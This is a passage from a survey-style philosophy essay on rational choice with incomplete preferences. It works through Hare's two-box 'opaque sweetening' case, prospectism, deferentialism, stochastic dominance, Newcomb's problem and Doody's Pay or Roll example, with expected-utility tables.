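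You should take the left box, which gives you an even chance of an outcome that you vastly prefer to any other. Suppose, for illustration, that each voucher is worth 100 to you and the dollar is worth 1, and that a suit is worth 10 alongside the suit-shop voucher and 200 alongside the casual one. The right box is then worth 111 on heads and 101 on tails, an average of 106. The left box is worth 300 on heads and 100 on tails, an average of 200. Filling your preferential gap in other ways would change these figures but not the result, provided your preference for the casual voucher with a suit is strong enough. You will also favour the left box if you compare the boxes only within each state, because you strongly prefer its contents on heads and have no preference on tails.

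If we count the good things one at a time, either box gives you an even chance of the suit-shop voucher, an even chance of the casual voucher, and an even chance of the added suit. The only difference is the dollar, which you get for certain from the right box. Every reason for taking the left box therefore seems to be a reason for taking the right one too, and the dollar is a further reason for taking the right one. By Hare's principle, you would have to take the right box.

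Bales and colleagues conclude that either the principle is wrong or we shouldn't break reasons down into chances of getting separate things. They recommend keeping the principle. In the original case, they say, the woman's reasons should concern only the four complete outcomes (A, A+, B and B+), not the dollar by itself. They also point out that decision theorists evaluate complete outcomes because the parts of an outcome can affect one another's value.

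The obvious defence for Hare is to count the casual voucher *together with a suit* as a reason. The left box gives you an even chance of this combination, and the right box gives you none. So you have a reason to take the left box rather than the right one, and it is much stronger than the dollar. Hare's principle applies only when all the reasons are on one side, so it no longer implies that you should take the right box.

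The combination matters to you because of what you want the clothes for, so putting it on the list is not just a way to make the left box win. You want to be comfortable, and you want to wear a suit to the monthly meeting. With the left box you can wear a suit to the meeting however the coin landed, since on heads the box contains a suit and on tails it contains a voucher to buy one. With the right box you will have a suit only on heads. You have an even chance of comfortable clothes with either box. So the left box raises your chance of impressing your bosses from a half to certainty, and the right box's only advantage is the dollar. The original count should have included the things you care about rather than the things the charity gives away.

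If Hare can count combinations, so can his opponents, and they might look for one that favours the plain box in the original case, but it is hard to see what it could be. Whichever box she takes, the woman has an even chance of the complete skiing holiday, with everything that goes well together in it, and an even chance of the complete beach holiday. The only combinations unique to the plain box are skiing without a dollar and the beach without a dollar, and she would rather have the dollar in both cases. The Two Charitable Boxes case is a good warning against careless counting, but it does not defeat the argument about the dollar.

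The argument still works even if she considers only complete outcomes, as Bales and colleagues recommend. The plain box gives her an even chance of exactly B and the sweetened box gives her none, so she might seem to have a reason to take the plain box. Doody considers a similar choice between an option that pays one dollar and another that pays two. Doody says that getting exactly one dollar may be a reason to choose the first option, but that the second dollar clearly outweighs it. Similarly, an even chance of B+ is better than an even chance of B, and an even chance of A+ is better than an even chance of A.

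Defenders of the plain box will not accept this last comparison, however, because they think that only comparisons within a state count. This one is between B, which is in the plain box if the coin landed heads, and B+, which is in the sweetened box if the coin landed tails.

### Weighing each consideration separately

Francis and Gustafsson give a version of the argument from reasons that doesn't compare outcomes in different states. They begin with the idea behind Schoenfield's LINK, that rules for choosing between gambles should serve our concern for how things finally turn out. They call this idea the primacy of final outcomes and ask what it requires.

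Rationality can't require us always to choose the gamble that is more likely to give us the outcome we prefer, because it is sometimes sensible to accept a 40 per cent chance of a large prize. Perhaps rationality requires us to consider how much better one outcome is than another in each state, and to count a state as neutral if we have no preference between its outcomes. That would permit taking either box, but it would also bring back the circular preferences that Strong Competitiveness leads to.

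Their own proposal is that any consideration in favour of a gamble must come from considerations in favour of its final outcomes. By a consideration they mean a respect in which someone prefers one thing to another, such as its pay. They apply this to a person who could become a lawyer or a poet. The law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. She has no precise way of trading one against the other, so she has a preferential gap between the careers. She then has to choose between two gambles on a fair coin, one of which adds a dollar to her salary:

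| | Heads (½) | Tails (½) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened gamble | Poet and $1 | Lawyer and $1 |

The sweetened gamble gives her the more fulfilling career on heads, and the plain gamble does so on tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, and the difference in fulfilment is the same either way because the same two careers are involved. So fulfilment does not favour either gamble.

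Pay slightly favours the sweetened gamble. Suppose a lawyer earns $150,000 and a poet earns $30,000. On heads, the plain gamble pays her $119,999 more than the sweetened one. On tails, the sweetened gamble pays her $120,001 more. The sweetened gamble therefore pays a dollar more on average. So of the two things she cares about, pay favours the sweetened gamble and the other favours neither.

The reasoning works for any list of considerations. Let v(X) stand for how well an outcome X does in one particular respect, such as fulfilment, sunshine or money. For the holidays, the sweetened box's average advantage in that respect is

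½[v(A+) − v(B)] + ½[v(B+) − v(A)],

where the first bracket compares the boxes if the coin landed heads and the second compares them if it landed tails. Rearranged, this is

½[v(A+) − v(A)] + ½[v(B+) − v(B)].

The dollar makes no difference to how sunny or snowy a holiday is, so the total is zero for sun and snow and positive for money. The same rearrangement gave the answer earlier for someone with a complete ranking. The woman doesn't need one here, because she only has to compare sun with sun and snow with snow, not decide how much sun is worth how much snow.

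Francis and Gustafsson cite Hare and Doody for similar arguments, but their own has the advantage that each bracket in the first formula compares what the two boxes would give her in the same state. A defender of the plain box therefore can't object that the comparison crosses from one state to another. But the argument gives a clear answer only when no consideration favours the other gamble. In Two Charitable Boxes, your chance of impressing your bosses favours the left box and the dollar favours the right, so you would still have to weigh one against the other.

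On this understanding, concern for final outcomes is a reason against permitting the plain box. Someone who compares the gambles by overall preference finds that fulfilment and pay conflict on heads, so she records no preference, and she does the same for tails. She thereby ignores the fact that the conflict on tails is the conflict on heads in reverse, with a dollar added. The rule is charged with an "overall-ranking fetish" because she may not count pay and fulfilment under the rule unless they add up to an overall preference in some state.

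### What a defender of overall preferences can answer

A defender can say that "fetish" misdescribes how people care about their overall preferences. If someone prefers the beach all things considered, her preference is her verdict on the sun, the snow and the money taken together, in the combinations in which she would get them. She doesn't want a high ranking in addition to the sun. The example of the suit and the casual clothes showed that valuing things separately can be misleading. By sticking to overall preferences, she never overlooks how one good thing affects the value of another.

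This reply is fair where she has an overall preference. But in the two-box case she has none in either state, so she has no verdict to stick to. The defender has to add that when her considerations don't produce an overall preference, they have no further bearing on what she should do. That is a general claim about how reasons depend on preferences, and a critic need not accept it just because the parts of an outcome sometimes interact, especially since the dollar doesn't interact with either holiday.

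Lederman objects more specifically to weighing considerations separately, using Mira, the collector of marbles and matchsticks. She is offered a game in which she wins four matchsticks and loses two marbles on heads, and wins four marbles and loses two matchsticks on tails. On average she gains one of each, so each consideration by itself favours playing. Yet she doesn't prefer either result to keeping what she has. Mira doesn't like coin tosses, and Lederman thinks that if she prefers neither result, nothing could explain a preference for the game. On this diagnosis, the averages leave out how the goods are distributed. They would be the same if she won four of each on heads and lost two of each on tails, but in the game she is offered, she can gain one good only by losing some of the other.

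This is a serious objection to weighing considerations separately in every case, but it doesn't support the woman's choice of the plain box. Mira is comparing two lopsided prizes with a collection unlike either of them. The lawyer and poet gambles contain the same two lopsided careers, so comparing the gambles' averages overlooks nothing about how pay and fulfilment go together in each career. A preference for the sweetened gamble is also easy to explain, since its prizes include being a poet with an extra dollar, which the person prefers to being a poet without one.

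The averages leave out which career she would otherwise have had, and a defender can insist that this is what matters. If the coin landed heads, choosing the sweetened gamble means having poetry instead of law, and if it landed tails, it means having law instead of poetry. Only one of these will happen, so any fulfilment she would have gained on heads is no comfort to her if the coin landed tails.

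That is true, but it is true of every gamble that someone might lose. Defenders of the plain box accept that, in the case of the sick child, what pill A gains in some states makes up for the headache in others. They would have to explain why fulfilment gained on heads can't make up for the same amount of fulfilment lost on tails. The explanation can't be that the two are hard to compare, because the person's gap is between fulfilment and money, and here she is only comparing equal amounts of fulfilment with equal probabilities.

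## The argument from prospects: compare chances, not states

The hardest objections to the argument from reasons are about whether we may break a holiday down into snow, sun and money. Hare's second argument for taking the dollar treats each outcome as a whole. It starts from the simpler decision in which the woman can take a single closed box with or without a dollar. Hare and his critics agree that she must take the dollar in this case.

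The table puts that decision next to the one with two boxes:

| | Heads (½) | Tails (½) |
|---|---|---|
| Single box and the dollar | A+ | B+ |
| Single box alone | A | B |
| Sweetened box | A+ | B+ |
| Plain box | B | A |

The sweetened box gives the same outcome in each state as the single box plus the dollar. The plain box gives the same outcomes as the single box alone, but with the holidays swapped between the states. A prospect doesn't specify which state yields which outcome, so both decisions offer the woman the same two prospects: an even chance of A+ or B+, and an even chance of A or B.

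To get from one decision to the other, Hare uses a principle he calls Prospects Determine Permissibility, which Bales and colleagues quote. On this principle, what a person may rationally do depends only on the prospects of the options open to her. The argument is then short:

1. With the single box, the woman must take the dollar.
2. The two boxes offer her the same prospects as the single box with and without the dollar.
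3. The prospects of her options determine what she may do.
4. So she must take the sweetened box.

Bales and colleagues accept the first two steps and reject the third.

### Why the arrangement might not matter

Anyone who uses expected utility already ignores how outcomes are arranged across states, because the formula contains only outcomes and their probabilities. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 100. A level ticket pays that many dollars. A shifted ticket pays $1 more than the number drawn, except that it pays $1 if the number is 100. The shifted ticket pays more on ninety-nine of the hundred draws. But both tickets give a one per cent chance of each whole-dollar amount from $1 to $100, so expected utility theory values them equally. If the level ticket paid a cent more, the theory would require you to choose it over the shifted ticket.

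The argument also depends on the woman not caring about the coin. If she would hate to leave a beach holiday behind in the other box, then "skiing, with the beach left behind" is a different outcome from "skiing, with no beach on offer", since an outcome includes everything she cares about. The single box and the two boxes would then offer different prospects, and step 2 would fail. But that changes the example and doesn't count against the principle. To reject the principle, a defender of the plain box has to hold that the arrangement affects what she may do even though she doesn't care about it.

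This is a bit odd but not absurd, because the arrangement determines which of her preferences her choice can satisfy. With the single box, she is in fact choosing either between A+ and A or between B+ and B, whereas with two boxes she never faces either of those choices.

Expected utility theory also supports the principle less than it seems to. Someone with a complete ranking can compare the tickets draw by draw instead. The shifted ticket gains a dollar on ninety-nine draws and loses $99 on the other, which comes out even. If one option yields x₁ in the first state, x₂ in the second and so on, and its rival yields y₁, y₂ and so on, then

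p₁[u(x₁) − u(y₁)] + p₂[u(x₂) − u(y₂)] + … = [p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …] − [p₁u(y₁) + p₂u(y₂) + …].

The left side compares the options within each state, and the right side compares their prospects. The two sides are always equal, so ordinary cases can't show which comparison is fundamental. The two methods can give different answers only when a choice involves gaps in preference.

### Prospectism, with numbers

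Hare built a full rule of choice, called prospectism, around the principle. You first list the coherent completions of a person's preferences, which are the complete rankings that keep every preference she has and fill every gap. Then you work out the expected utility of each option on each completion. She may choose an option only if its expected utility is highest, or joint highest, on at least one completion.

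There are five ways to complete the woman's ranking of skiing (A), skiing with a dollar (A+), and the beach (B). A+ stays above A in all of them, and B can go above both, level with A+, between them, level with A, or below both. If all three are on offer in open boxes, so that she can see what she is getting, A+ comes top on some completions and B on others, but A never does. Prospectism therefore lets her choose the beach or skiing with the dollar, but not skiing without it.

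When the boxes are closed, we need numbers as well as an order. A completion must therefore rank gambles too, because that ranking fixes the gap in value between the holidays relative to the value of a dollar. For example, a ski-first completion might assign 10 to A and 6 to B, and a beach-first completion 6 to A and 10 to B, with the dollar adding 0.1 to either holiday.

| | Ski-first (A = 10, B = 6) | Beach-first (A = 6, B = 10) |
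|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | ½(10.1) + ½(6.1) = 8.1 | ½(6.1) + ½(10.1) = 8.1 |
| Plain box | ½(6) + ½(10) = 8.0 | ½(10) + ½(6) = 8.0 |

The completions rank the holidays differently, but both boxes give the same chance of whichever holiday a completion ranks higher, so all the completions rank the boxes the same way.

In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody gives a short proof that this result doesn't depend on the numbers. On any completion, the sweetened box's advantage in expected utility is ½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)], the same as for someone with a complete ranking. Every completion keeps the woman's preference for having the dollar, so both brackets are positive. The plain box therefore never has the highest expected utility, and prospectism forbids choosing it.

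Others proposed similar rules before Hare. Doody lists those of I. J. Good, Isaac Levi, Amartya Sen and Paul Weirich, and remarks that among economists such views are "nearly the only game in town". Such rules can differ on which completions should count. In one of Doody's examples, someone cares about how healthy and how delicious a dessert is. Apple pie is the most delicious and the least healthy, blueberries are the reverse, and a cantaloupe cake is slightly healthier than the pie and slightly more delicious than the blueberries. She has no preference between any two of them, so some coherent completion puts the cake first, and prospectism lets her choose it.

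But perhaps no way of trading health against taste would put the cake first. Suppose the pie scores 10 for taste and 1 for health, the blueberries 1 and 10, and the cake 2 for each. The cake beats the pie only if taste gets less than a ninth of the weight, and beats the blueberries only if taste gets more than eight ninths, so it can't beat both. One might therefore count only the completions that match some way of weighing what she cares about. (Kaivanto's *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) proposes a refinement based on the whole set of completions.) This restriction makes no difference for the two boxes, because the proof works for any set of completions, so long as each keeps her preference for having the dollar.

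### Stochastic Dominance

Stochastic Dominance gives the same verdict on the boxes without completions or expected utilities. As Francis and Gustafsson state it, the principle requires you to prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer. The sweetened box gives the woman a half chance of A+ where the plain box gives her a half chance of A, and a half chance of B+ where the plain box gives her a half chance of B. She prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and these pairs cover all the chances, so she must prefer the sweetened box.

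Stochastic Dominance is much weaker than prospectism. If every chance in one gamble can be paired with an equal chance of something preferred in the other, the second gamble has the higher expected utility on every completion. So prospectism requires everything that Stochastic Dominance requires, but the reverse isn't true. For example, Stochastic Dominance doesn't settle a choice between a certain dollar and a 99 per cent chance of a thousand dollars, because the gamble might pay nothing. A very cautious person who rejects expected utility theory could accept Stochastic Dominance and take the certain dollar, but she would still have to take the sweetened box.

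Stochastic Dominance is easiest to apply to things that people can rank completely, such as sums of money. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that we should also compare lotteries this way when there are gaps between some of their outcomes. ("Opaque sweetening" is the usual name for cases like the two boxes.)

With money, it is enough to check, for each sum, that one gamble gives at least as good a chance of getting that sum or more. With gaps, the same check can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the woman can have the plain box, which is certain to contain a holiday, or a gamble with a half chance of both holidays and a half chance of nothing. She would prefer both holidays to either one. The gamble and the box each give her a half chance of something at least as preferable as skiing, and a half chance of something at least as preferable as the beach.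 The gamble also gives her a half chance of both. Checking outcomes one at a time would therefore favour the gamble, even though it has a half chance of leaving her with nothing.

Unlike the check, pairing off the chances takes into account that the box is certain to give her one holiday or the other. If we pair the gamble's half chance of both holidays with the box's half chance of skiing, we have to pair the gamble's half chance of nothing with the box's half chance of the beach. So Stochastic Dominance, understood as pairing, allows her to keep the box. The sweetened box passes this stricter test against the plain one.

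Pairing also makes it easier to see why gaps shouldn't disturb the principle. Imagine rearranging the plain box so that it yields A on heads and B on tails. Its prospect is the same as before, and the sweetened box now gives the woman something she prefers in both states. The rearranged box is just the single closed box without its dollar, so this is Hare's comparison again. It combines ordinary dominance with the idea that the arrangement doesn't matter, and at no point does anyone have to compare skiing with the beach. A person who accepts both ideas has no obvious reason to drop Stochastic Dominance when she has a gap. (There is a separate argument for it that uses an extra coin flip.)

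This makes the Never Worse Principle harder to accept than if it ruled out only Hare's rule, which relies on completions. Bales and colleagues acknowledge "significant tension" between their principle and any theory on which two options with the same prospects are equally desirable.

### Dominance and the roll of a die

Bales and colleagues reply that the single-box case gives little support to a rule about prospects. Dominance reasoning makes it clear that the woman must take the dollar there, but that reasoning doesn't carry over to two boxes.

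They are probably right about where the intuition comes from, but Hare's argument doesn't depend on its source. Step 1 is only the claim that she must take the dollar, which is true whatever explains it. The objection does remove one reason for believing step 3. If only her prospects could explain why she must take the dollar with the single box, that case would be evidence that prospects determine what she may do. But dominance explains it equally well, so step 3 needs other support, such as the point that she doesn't care how the coin landed.

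Bales and colleagues press their objection by replacing the coin with a die. Suppose the single box holds the ski voucher if the die landed on six and the beach voucher otherwise. The woman must still take the dollar, since dominance reasoning works at any odds. One might expect prospectism to require the sweetened box at these odds too. In the two-box version, the sweetened box holds the ski voucher with probability 1/6 and the beach voucher with probability 5/6, and the plain box holds whichever voucher is left. On the two completions used earlier, the expected utilities are now:

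| | Ski-first (A = 10, B = 6) | Beach-first (A = 6, B = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | ⅙(10.1) + ⅚(6.1) ≈ 6.77 | ⅙(6.1) + ⅚(10.1) ≈ 9.43 |
| Plain box | ⅙(6) + ⅚(10) ≈ 9.33 | ⅙(10) + ⅚(6) ≈ 6.67 |

Each box is best on one completion of the preferences, so prospectism permits choosing either. Bales and colleagues call this "a surprising mismatch" between the rule and its intuitive justification.

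But this seems to be what a rule about prospects should imply. If the woman takes the plain box, she will now probably go skiing, and if she takes the sweetened box, she will probably go to the beach. If she is torn between the holidays, she can reasonably be torn between these boxes, and she can explain taking the plain one by saying that it gave her a better chance of skiing. Suppose the chance that the ski voucher is in the sweetened box then shrinks to zero. She now knows what is in each box, and everyone agrees that she may take either. So any rule that requires her to take the sweetened box at even odds must stop requiring it at some point as that chance falls from one half to zero.

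A better worry is that prospectism stops requiring it too soon. Let p be the probability that the ski voucher is in the sweetened box, and let d be the value of the dollar. The sweetened box's advantage in expected utility is

d + (2p − 1)[u(A) − u(B)].

At even odds the second term is zero and only the dollar is left. At any other odds, the second term can outweigh the dollar on a completion that sets the values of the holidays far enough apart. If p is 0.499, for instance, a completion on which skiing is worth over $500 more than the beach favours the plain box. Bales and colleagues accordingly say that prospectism requires taking the dollar only when the woman's credences, her degrees of confidence, are "perfectly balanced". It would be strange for a requirement of rationality to disappear because a coin was very slightly biased.

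But her own preferences limit how far apart a completion can put the holidays. A small bonus doesn't make her prefer either one, but a large enough bonus does. Say she would choose either holiday with an extra $1,000 over the other without it. Every coherent completion has to keep those preferences, so if each dollar matters to her as much as the last, no completion can put the holidays $1,000 or more apart. She must then take the sweetened box whenever p is between 0.4995 and 0.5005. The range is narrow because the bonus is only a dollar, and with a bonus of $100 it runs from 0.45 to 0.55. Stochastic Dominance by itself requires her to take the sweetened box only when the odds are exactly even. At any other odds it requires nothing, because pairing off the chances leaves some chance of one holiday to set against an equal chance of the other.

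Bales and colleagues also consider a rule that ignores probabilities. It forbids an option if one of its possible outcomes is worse than one of a rival's, and none is better than any of the rival's. The woman would then have to take the dollar at any odds short of certainty, including a million to one. They reject the rule because it sometimes forbids every option. Suppose there is a third holiday, a city break (C), with gaps between all three, and she is offered three boxes. The first might hold A+ or B, the second B+ or C, and the third C+ or A. The rule forbids the first box because B is worse than the second's B+, the second because C is worse than the third's C+, and the third because A is worse than the first's A+. Prospectism permits all three at even odds, since on a completion that makes the holidays equal, the boxes are equal too.

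### Prospects in rescue cases

In *The Limits of Kindness*, Hare applied prospectism to much graver choices than which way to row. Harman's (2015) review of the book describes one. You have picked up one of three people, Amy, Brian and Celia, and the other two will die slowly on distant islands unless you reach them. The only available fuel is your passenger's body. Someone has taped the passenger into a gorilla suit, so you don't know which of the three it is. As Harman reconstructs the argument, killing the passenger gives each of the three a one-third chance of a quick, painless death and a two-thirds chance of a long life. Refraining gives each a two-thirds chance of a slow, painful death and a one-third chance of a long life. Everyone's prospects are better if you kill the passenger, so Hare concludes that you should.

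Harman suggests that an opponent could name the passenger Sam and point out that killing Sam doesn't give Sam a two-thirds chance of survival. This resembles the attempt to find a reason for the plain box in "whichever holiday is inside it", but it is stronger because you may owe it to the person in front of you, whoever they are, not to kill them, while the woman owes nothing to a voucher. So someone could reject Hare's conclusion about the passenger and still think that the woman must take the dollar.

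## What follows from knowing that neither outcome will be preferred

The woman knows that, however the coin landed, she does not prefer what is in the sweetened box to what is in the plain one. This fact is not part of either box's prospect. Both sides accept that she knows it, but they disagree about what it allows her to do.

Suppose somebody lifts the lids before she chooses. Whatever she sees, she will be torn, and nobody doubts that she may then take the box without the dollar. She knows this in advance, so it seems odd that she should have to look inside before she may take that box.

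### Deferring to a better-informed self

Hare based his first argument for permitting either box on this thought. As Bales and colleagues report it, the woman knows that if she could look inside the boxes, she would have no preference between them and would think she may take the plain one. Deferring to her fully informed and rational self must be at least permissible, so she may take the plain box now.

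Francis and Gustafsson break the argument into steps, which for the woman come to this:

1. She can be certain that, with full information, she would not prefer the sweetened box.
2. If she can be certain of that, she may lack a preference for the sweetened box now.
3. So she may lack a preference for the sweetened box now.

The first step is safe as long as learning how the coin landed doesn't change what she wants from a holiday. The second step needs a defence, and a natural one is that people may in general adopt the attitudes they know they would have if they knew more.

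Reflection, a parallel principle in the theory of belief, requires a person's confidence in something now to match the confidence she expects to have later. In the best-known counterexamples, her later self has become irrational or has special information that other people can't get. Bales and colleagues point out that neither problem seems relevant to the boxes.

Hare's rule of deferentialism makes the idea precise by using coherent completions. Under prospectism, a single completion has to serve for every state. Under deferentialism, the completion may differ from state to state, and an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on some way of assigning completions to states. In effect, the woman defers to one better-informed self in case the coin landed heads and another in case it landed tails, and each of them may settle the hard choice in her own way. With the ski-first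 and beach-first completions used earlier (10 for the favoured holiday, 6 for the other and 0.1 for the dollar), the expected utilities are:

| Completion for heads | Completion for tails | Sweetened box | Plain box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski-first | Beach-first | ½(10.1) + ½(10.1) = 10.1 | ½(6) + ½(6) = 6 |
| Beach-first | Ski-first | ½(6.1) + ½(6.1) = 6.1 | ½(10) + ½(10) = 10 |

Each box comes out ahead on one assignment, so the woman may take either. With a single closed box she must still take the dollar, because every completion ranks A+ above A and B+ above B. Someone with no gaps has only one completion to assign, so for her deferentialism agrees with ordinary expected utility theory. (The rule does need a common scale, such as a fixed value for a dollar. Otherwise one could multiply all the numbers for one state by a thousand and make that state count for almost everything.)

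Schoenfield knew of no theory other than Hare's rule that was consistent with LINK, her principle that a person need not choose either option in particular if she is certain that neither will bring about greater value. She called the rule "probably a good place to start" but did not defend it. Bales and colleagues find much of it appealing. Their only stated reservation is that it violates Strong Competitiveness. For example, it allows the woman to give up a guaranteed skiing holiday and a dollar for an even chance of skiing or the beach, without the dollar. Prospectism also allows this exchange, on a completion that puts the beach far enough ahead of skiing, and Strong Competitiveness has enough problems that violating it is not a serious fault.

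### Where better-informed selves mislead

The idea that people may adopt their better-informed selves' attitudes is false as a general rule. Wlodek Rabinowicz gives a simple case in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). You can bet on heads or tails, and you win a dollar if you are right. You know that your better-informed self, who has seen the coin, will prefer one bet to the other. But before you see the coin, you should be indifferent between them.

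Rabinowicz uses the example to attack the general inference that two acts stand in some relation if their outcomes stand in that relation in every state. He does not name Hare's argument as a target. Francis and Gustafsson apply the point to deference, using two gambles that differ only in whether a small bonus comes on heads or on tails.

One could object that the bets are not really equal, because if the coin is going to land heads, the bet on heads is better, even though you don't know it yet. Rabinowicz accepts this as one way to think about an act's value, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose before she sees the coin.

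In Francis and Gustafsson's second case, you may also decline to bet. A correct bet wins $10 and an incorrect one loses $100. Your better-informed self will prefer one of the bets to declining. Yet each bet loses $45 on average, and you should obviously decline. The case of the sick child has the same structure, since a doctor who knew which pill was which would never prescribe pill A.

### Limiting deference to a lack of preference

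The woman wants to borrow only one attitude from her better-informed self, the lack of a preference for the sweetened box, so she doesn't need a general rule. But it is hard to explain why she may borrow this attitude and not others. Hare wrote of deferring to an "array of preferences", a phrase that Francis and Gustafsson find slightly unclear.

Francis and Gustafsson try two restrictions. The first would allow people to defer about how two options are related, but not about how they are *not* related. This excludes "not indifferent", which caused the trouble with the coin bet. But "either preferred or dispreferred" seems to be a positive relation, and it causes the same trouble. The restriction also seems to exclude "not preferred", which the argument needs. The second restriction would allow people to defer only about whatever decides which options they may choose. It fails in the case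 of the person who should decline to bet. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that the argument is "on shaky ground" until somebody explains why a lack of preference is special.

There is a fairly good reason to treat a lack of preference differently from a lack of indifference. In both betting cases, the better-informed selves disagree about which bet is preferable: the one who sees heads prefers the bet on heads, and the one who sees tails prefers the bet on tails. They agree only that they are not indifferent between the bets and that some bet is preferable to not betting. So one might allow a person to defer only when all her better-informed selves make the same comparison between the same two options: that the first is preferred, that the two are equally preferable, or that the first is not preferred. For someone with complete preferences, this rule never goes wrong. If the first option's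 outcome isn't preferred in any state, its utility never exceeds the other's, so its average utility can't either.

But this defence depends on complete preferences. When the woman has a gap, there is no zero or negative number behind her lack of preference. On the ski-first completion, the sweetened box is ahead by 4.1 if the coin landed heads and behind by 3.9 if it landed tails. On the beach-first completion, it is behind by 3.9 on heads and ahead by 4.1 on tails. No single completion can put it level or behind in both states, because that would require

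u(A) < u(A+) ≤ u(B) < u(B+) ≤ u(A),

which would make u(A) less than itself. Both of her better-informed selves would say "I have no preference", but they would be torn over opposite exchanges. One could have skiing and a dollar by giving up the beach, and the other could have the beach and a dollar by giving up skiing.

A deferentialist can reply that each of these selves may choose as she likes. She may go to the beach if the coin landed heads and go skiing if it landed tails. Neither choice is a mistake, and the deferentialist can add that they needn't fit a single ranking, because she will only ever make one of them. This position is coherent, but it judges the plain box one state at a time, and the two sides were arguing about whether she may do that. A critic will say that she is leaning towards the beach if the coin landed heads and towards skiing if it landed tails, although she doesn't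 care how it landed. The appeal to a better-informed self makes comparison within states more vivid, but adds little to the case for it.

Deference is more persuasive when a person *ought* to have no preference. Rabinowicz imagines that your mother will die very painfully in one outcome and your father in another, and that the small improvement is a slightly less painful death. Arguably you must neither prefer one parent's death nor be indifferent, so only a gap is permissible. Completions would represent you as having attitudes that you ought not to have. By contrast, nobody would object if the woman with the vouchers decided to prefer skiing.

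Rabinowicz asks which act is better, not which choice is rational, and he finds two claims compelling. The first is that two acts are incomparable if their outcomes are incomparable in every state. The second is that swapping an act's outcomes between equally likely states doesn't change its value. Suppose that under one act your mother dies if a fair coin lands heads and your father dies if it lands tails, and that the other act reverses this. The claims then conflict, because the first implies that the acts are incomparable and the second implies that they are equally good. Rabinowicz says he doesn't know how to resolve this. Anyone who takes the sweetened box because they think the arrangement of outcomes doesn't matter should be less confident about a choice like this one.

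### Newcomb's problem and LINK

LINK concerns what the woman already knows about how the outcomes compare, so Schoenfield's argument doesn't require a better-informed self. Doody objects in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* that one well-known version of expected utility theory violates LINK.

The counterexample is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already guessed what you will do, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to take it alone.

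Whatever the predictor guessed, you will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the opaque one. You know this, so LINK requires you to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because it weighs an option's outcomes by how likely they are given that you choose that option. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000.

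This violates the first part of LINK, about options that will certainly turn out better. In a slightly different case, evidential decision theory also violates the second part, on which the woman's permission depends. Suppose the transparent box is empty. You know that taking it as well will make no difference to what you get, so LINK permits either choice. But under evidential decision theory, the expected value is still $990,000 if you leave the empty box and $10,000 if you take it, so you are required to leave it.

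Doody thinks that evidential decision theory is probably wrong. Its main rival, causal decision theory, does entail LINK for anyone whose preferences a utility function can represent. On the causal theory, an option's expected utility is your best estimate of how much utility it would actually bring about. If you are certain that one option would bring about more utility than another, your estimate for it must be higher, and if you are certain that they would bring about the same amount, your estimates must be equal. Doody argues that LINK belongs to one conception of how to pursue one's ends rationally, and that a prospectist, like an evidential decision theorist, may have a different one.

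That is enough to answer Schoenfield's claim that no theory of expected value can work without LINK, but it does little to settle the two-box case. The woman's choice is no evidence about how the coin landed, whereas your choice in Newcomb's problem is evidence about what is in the opaque box. An evidential decision theorist could accept LINK whenever a choice is no evidence about the state. Bales and colleagues limit their own dominance principles in this way, so their argument for the plain box never depended on Newcomb's problem. The restricted version of LINK would still permit the plain box, and a prospectist who rejects this version needs an objection that applies even when the state is independent of the choice in every sense.

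### Knowledge and reasons

Doody reports that, in *The Limits of Kindness*, Hare argues that what matters is how the woman's knowledge affects her reasons. If she learns that the plain box is better, she has a reason to take it, presumably a decisive one. If she learns that the boxes are exactly equal, she can't have more reason to take the sweetened one. But if she learns only that she has a gap between their contents, she may still have a reason to take the sweetened box and no reason to take the plain one. On this account, LINK is attractive because it gives the right answer in the first two cases.

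Doody formulates a weaker principle, *Weak Link*. Under this principle, you may choose an option if you know that no other option is actually more valuable and you also have some reason to choose it over the others. If Hare is right, the woman has no such reason to take the plain box, so Weak Link does not imply that she may take it.

Doody's next example shows that a prospectist can't accept this compromise. It looks attractive for Hare's side because it would let them agree with Schoenfield that known comparisons between outcomes matter to rational choice, and still tell the woman to take the dollar.

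### Pay or Roll

The boxes are as before, with a dollar in the sweetened one, but the woman now has two new options. She can pay a small fee for the sweetened box, or roll a die for free, with five chances in six of getting the sweetened box and one in six of getting the plain one. Doody sets the fee at 15 cents. A fee of 10 cents makes the same point with a wider margin, and leaves her with 90 cents of the dollar if she pays.

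| | Heads, die gives plain box (1/12) | Heads, die gives sweetened box (5/12) | Tails, die gives plain box (1/12) | Tails, die gives sweetened box (5/12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Skiing and 90¢ | Skiing and 90¢ | Beach and 90¢ | Beach and 90¢ |
| Roll | Beach | Skiing and $1 | Skiing | Beach and $1 |

She has an even chance of each holiday whether she pays or rolls. Paying also leaves her with 90 cents for certain, while rolling gives her a five-sixths chance of a dollar, or about 83 cents on average. Doody assumes that small sums matter to her in proportion to their size and equally with either holiday, and that she has at most a slight taste for risk. Paying then has the higher expected utility on every completion, so prospectism forbids rolling. The result is the same for any fee below 16⅔ cents if she is neutral about risk, and for a small enough fee with nearly everyone else.

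Comparing the options state by state, however, favours rolling. If the die gives her the sweetened box, she gets the same holiday as if she had paid, and 10 cents more. If it gives her the plain box, she gets the other holiday, and she has no preference between that and what she would have had by paying. So rolling can't turn out worse, and it has a five in six chance of turning out better.

In Doody's terms, this means that rolling *predominates* over paying. Under the Principle of Predominance, an option is permissible if it predominates over every alternative. Prospectism violates this principle, even though the principle is weaker than both the Never Worse Principle and Strong Competitiveness. It is weaker than the Never Worse Principle because it does not apply to the original two boxes, neither of which ever gives the woman something she prefers to what is in the other. It is weaker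 than Strong Competitiveness because it permits an option without requiring it.

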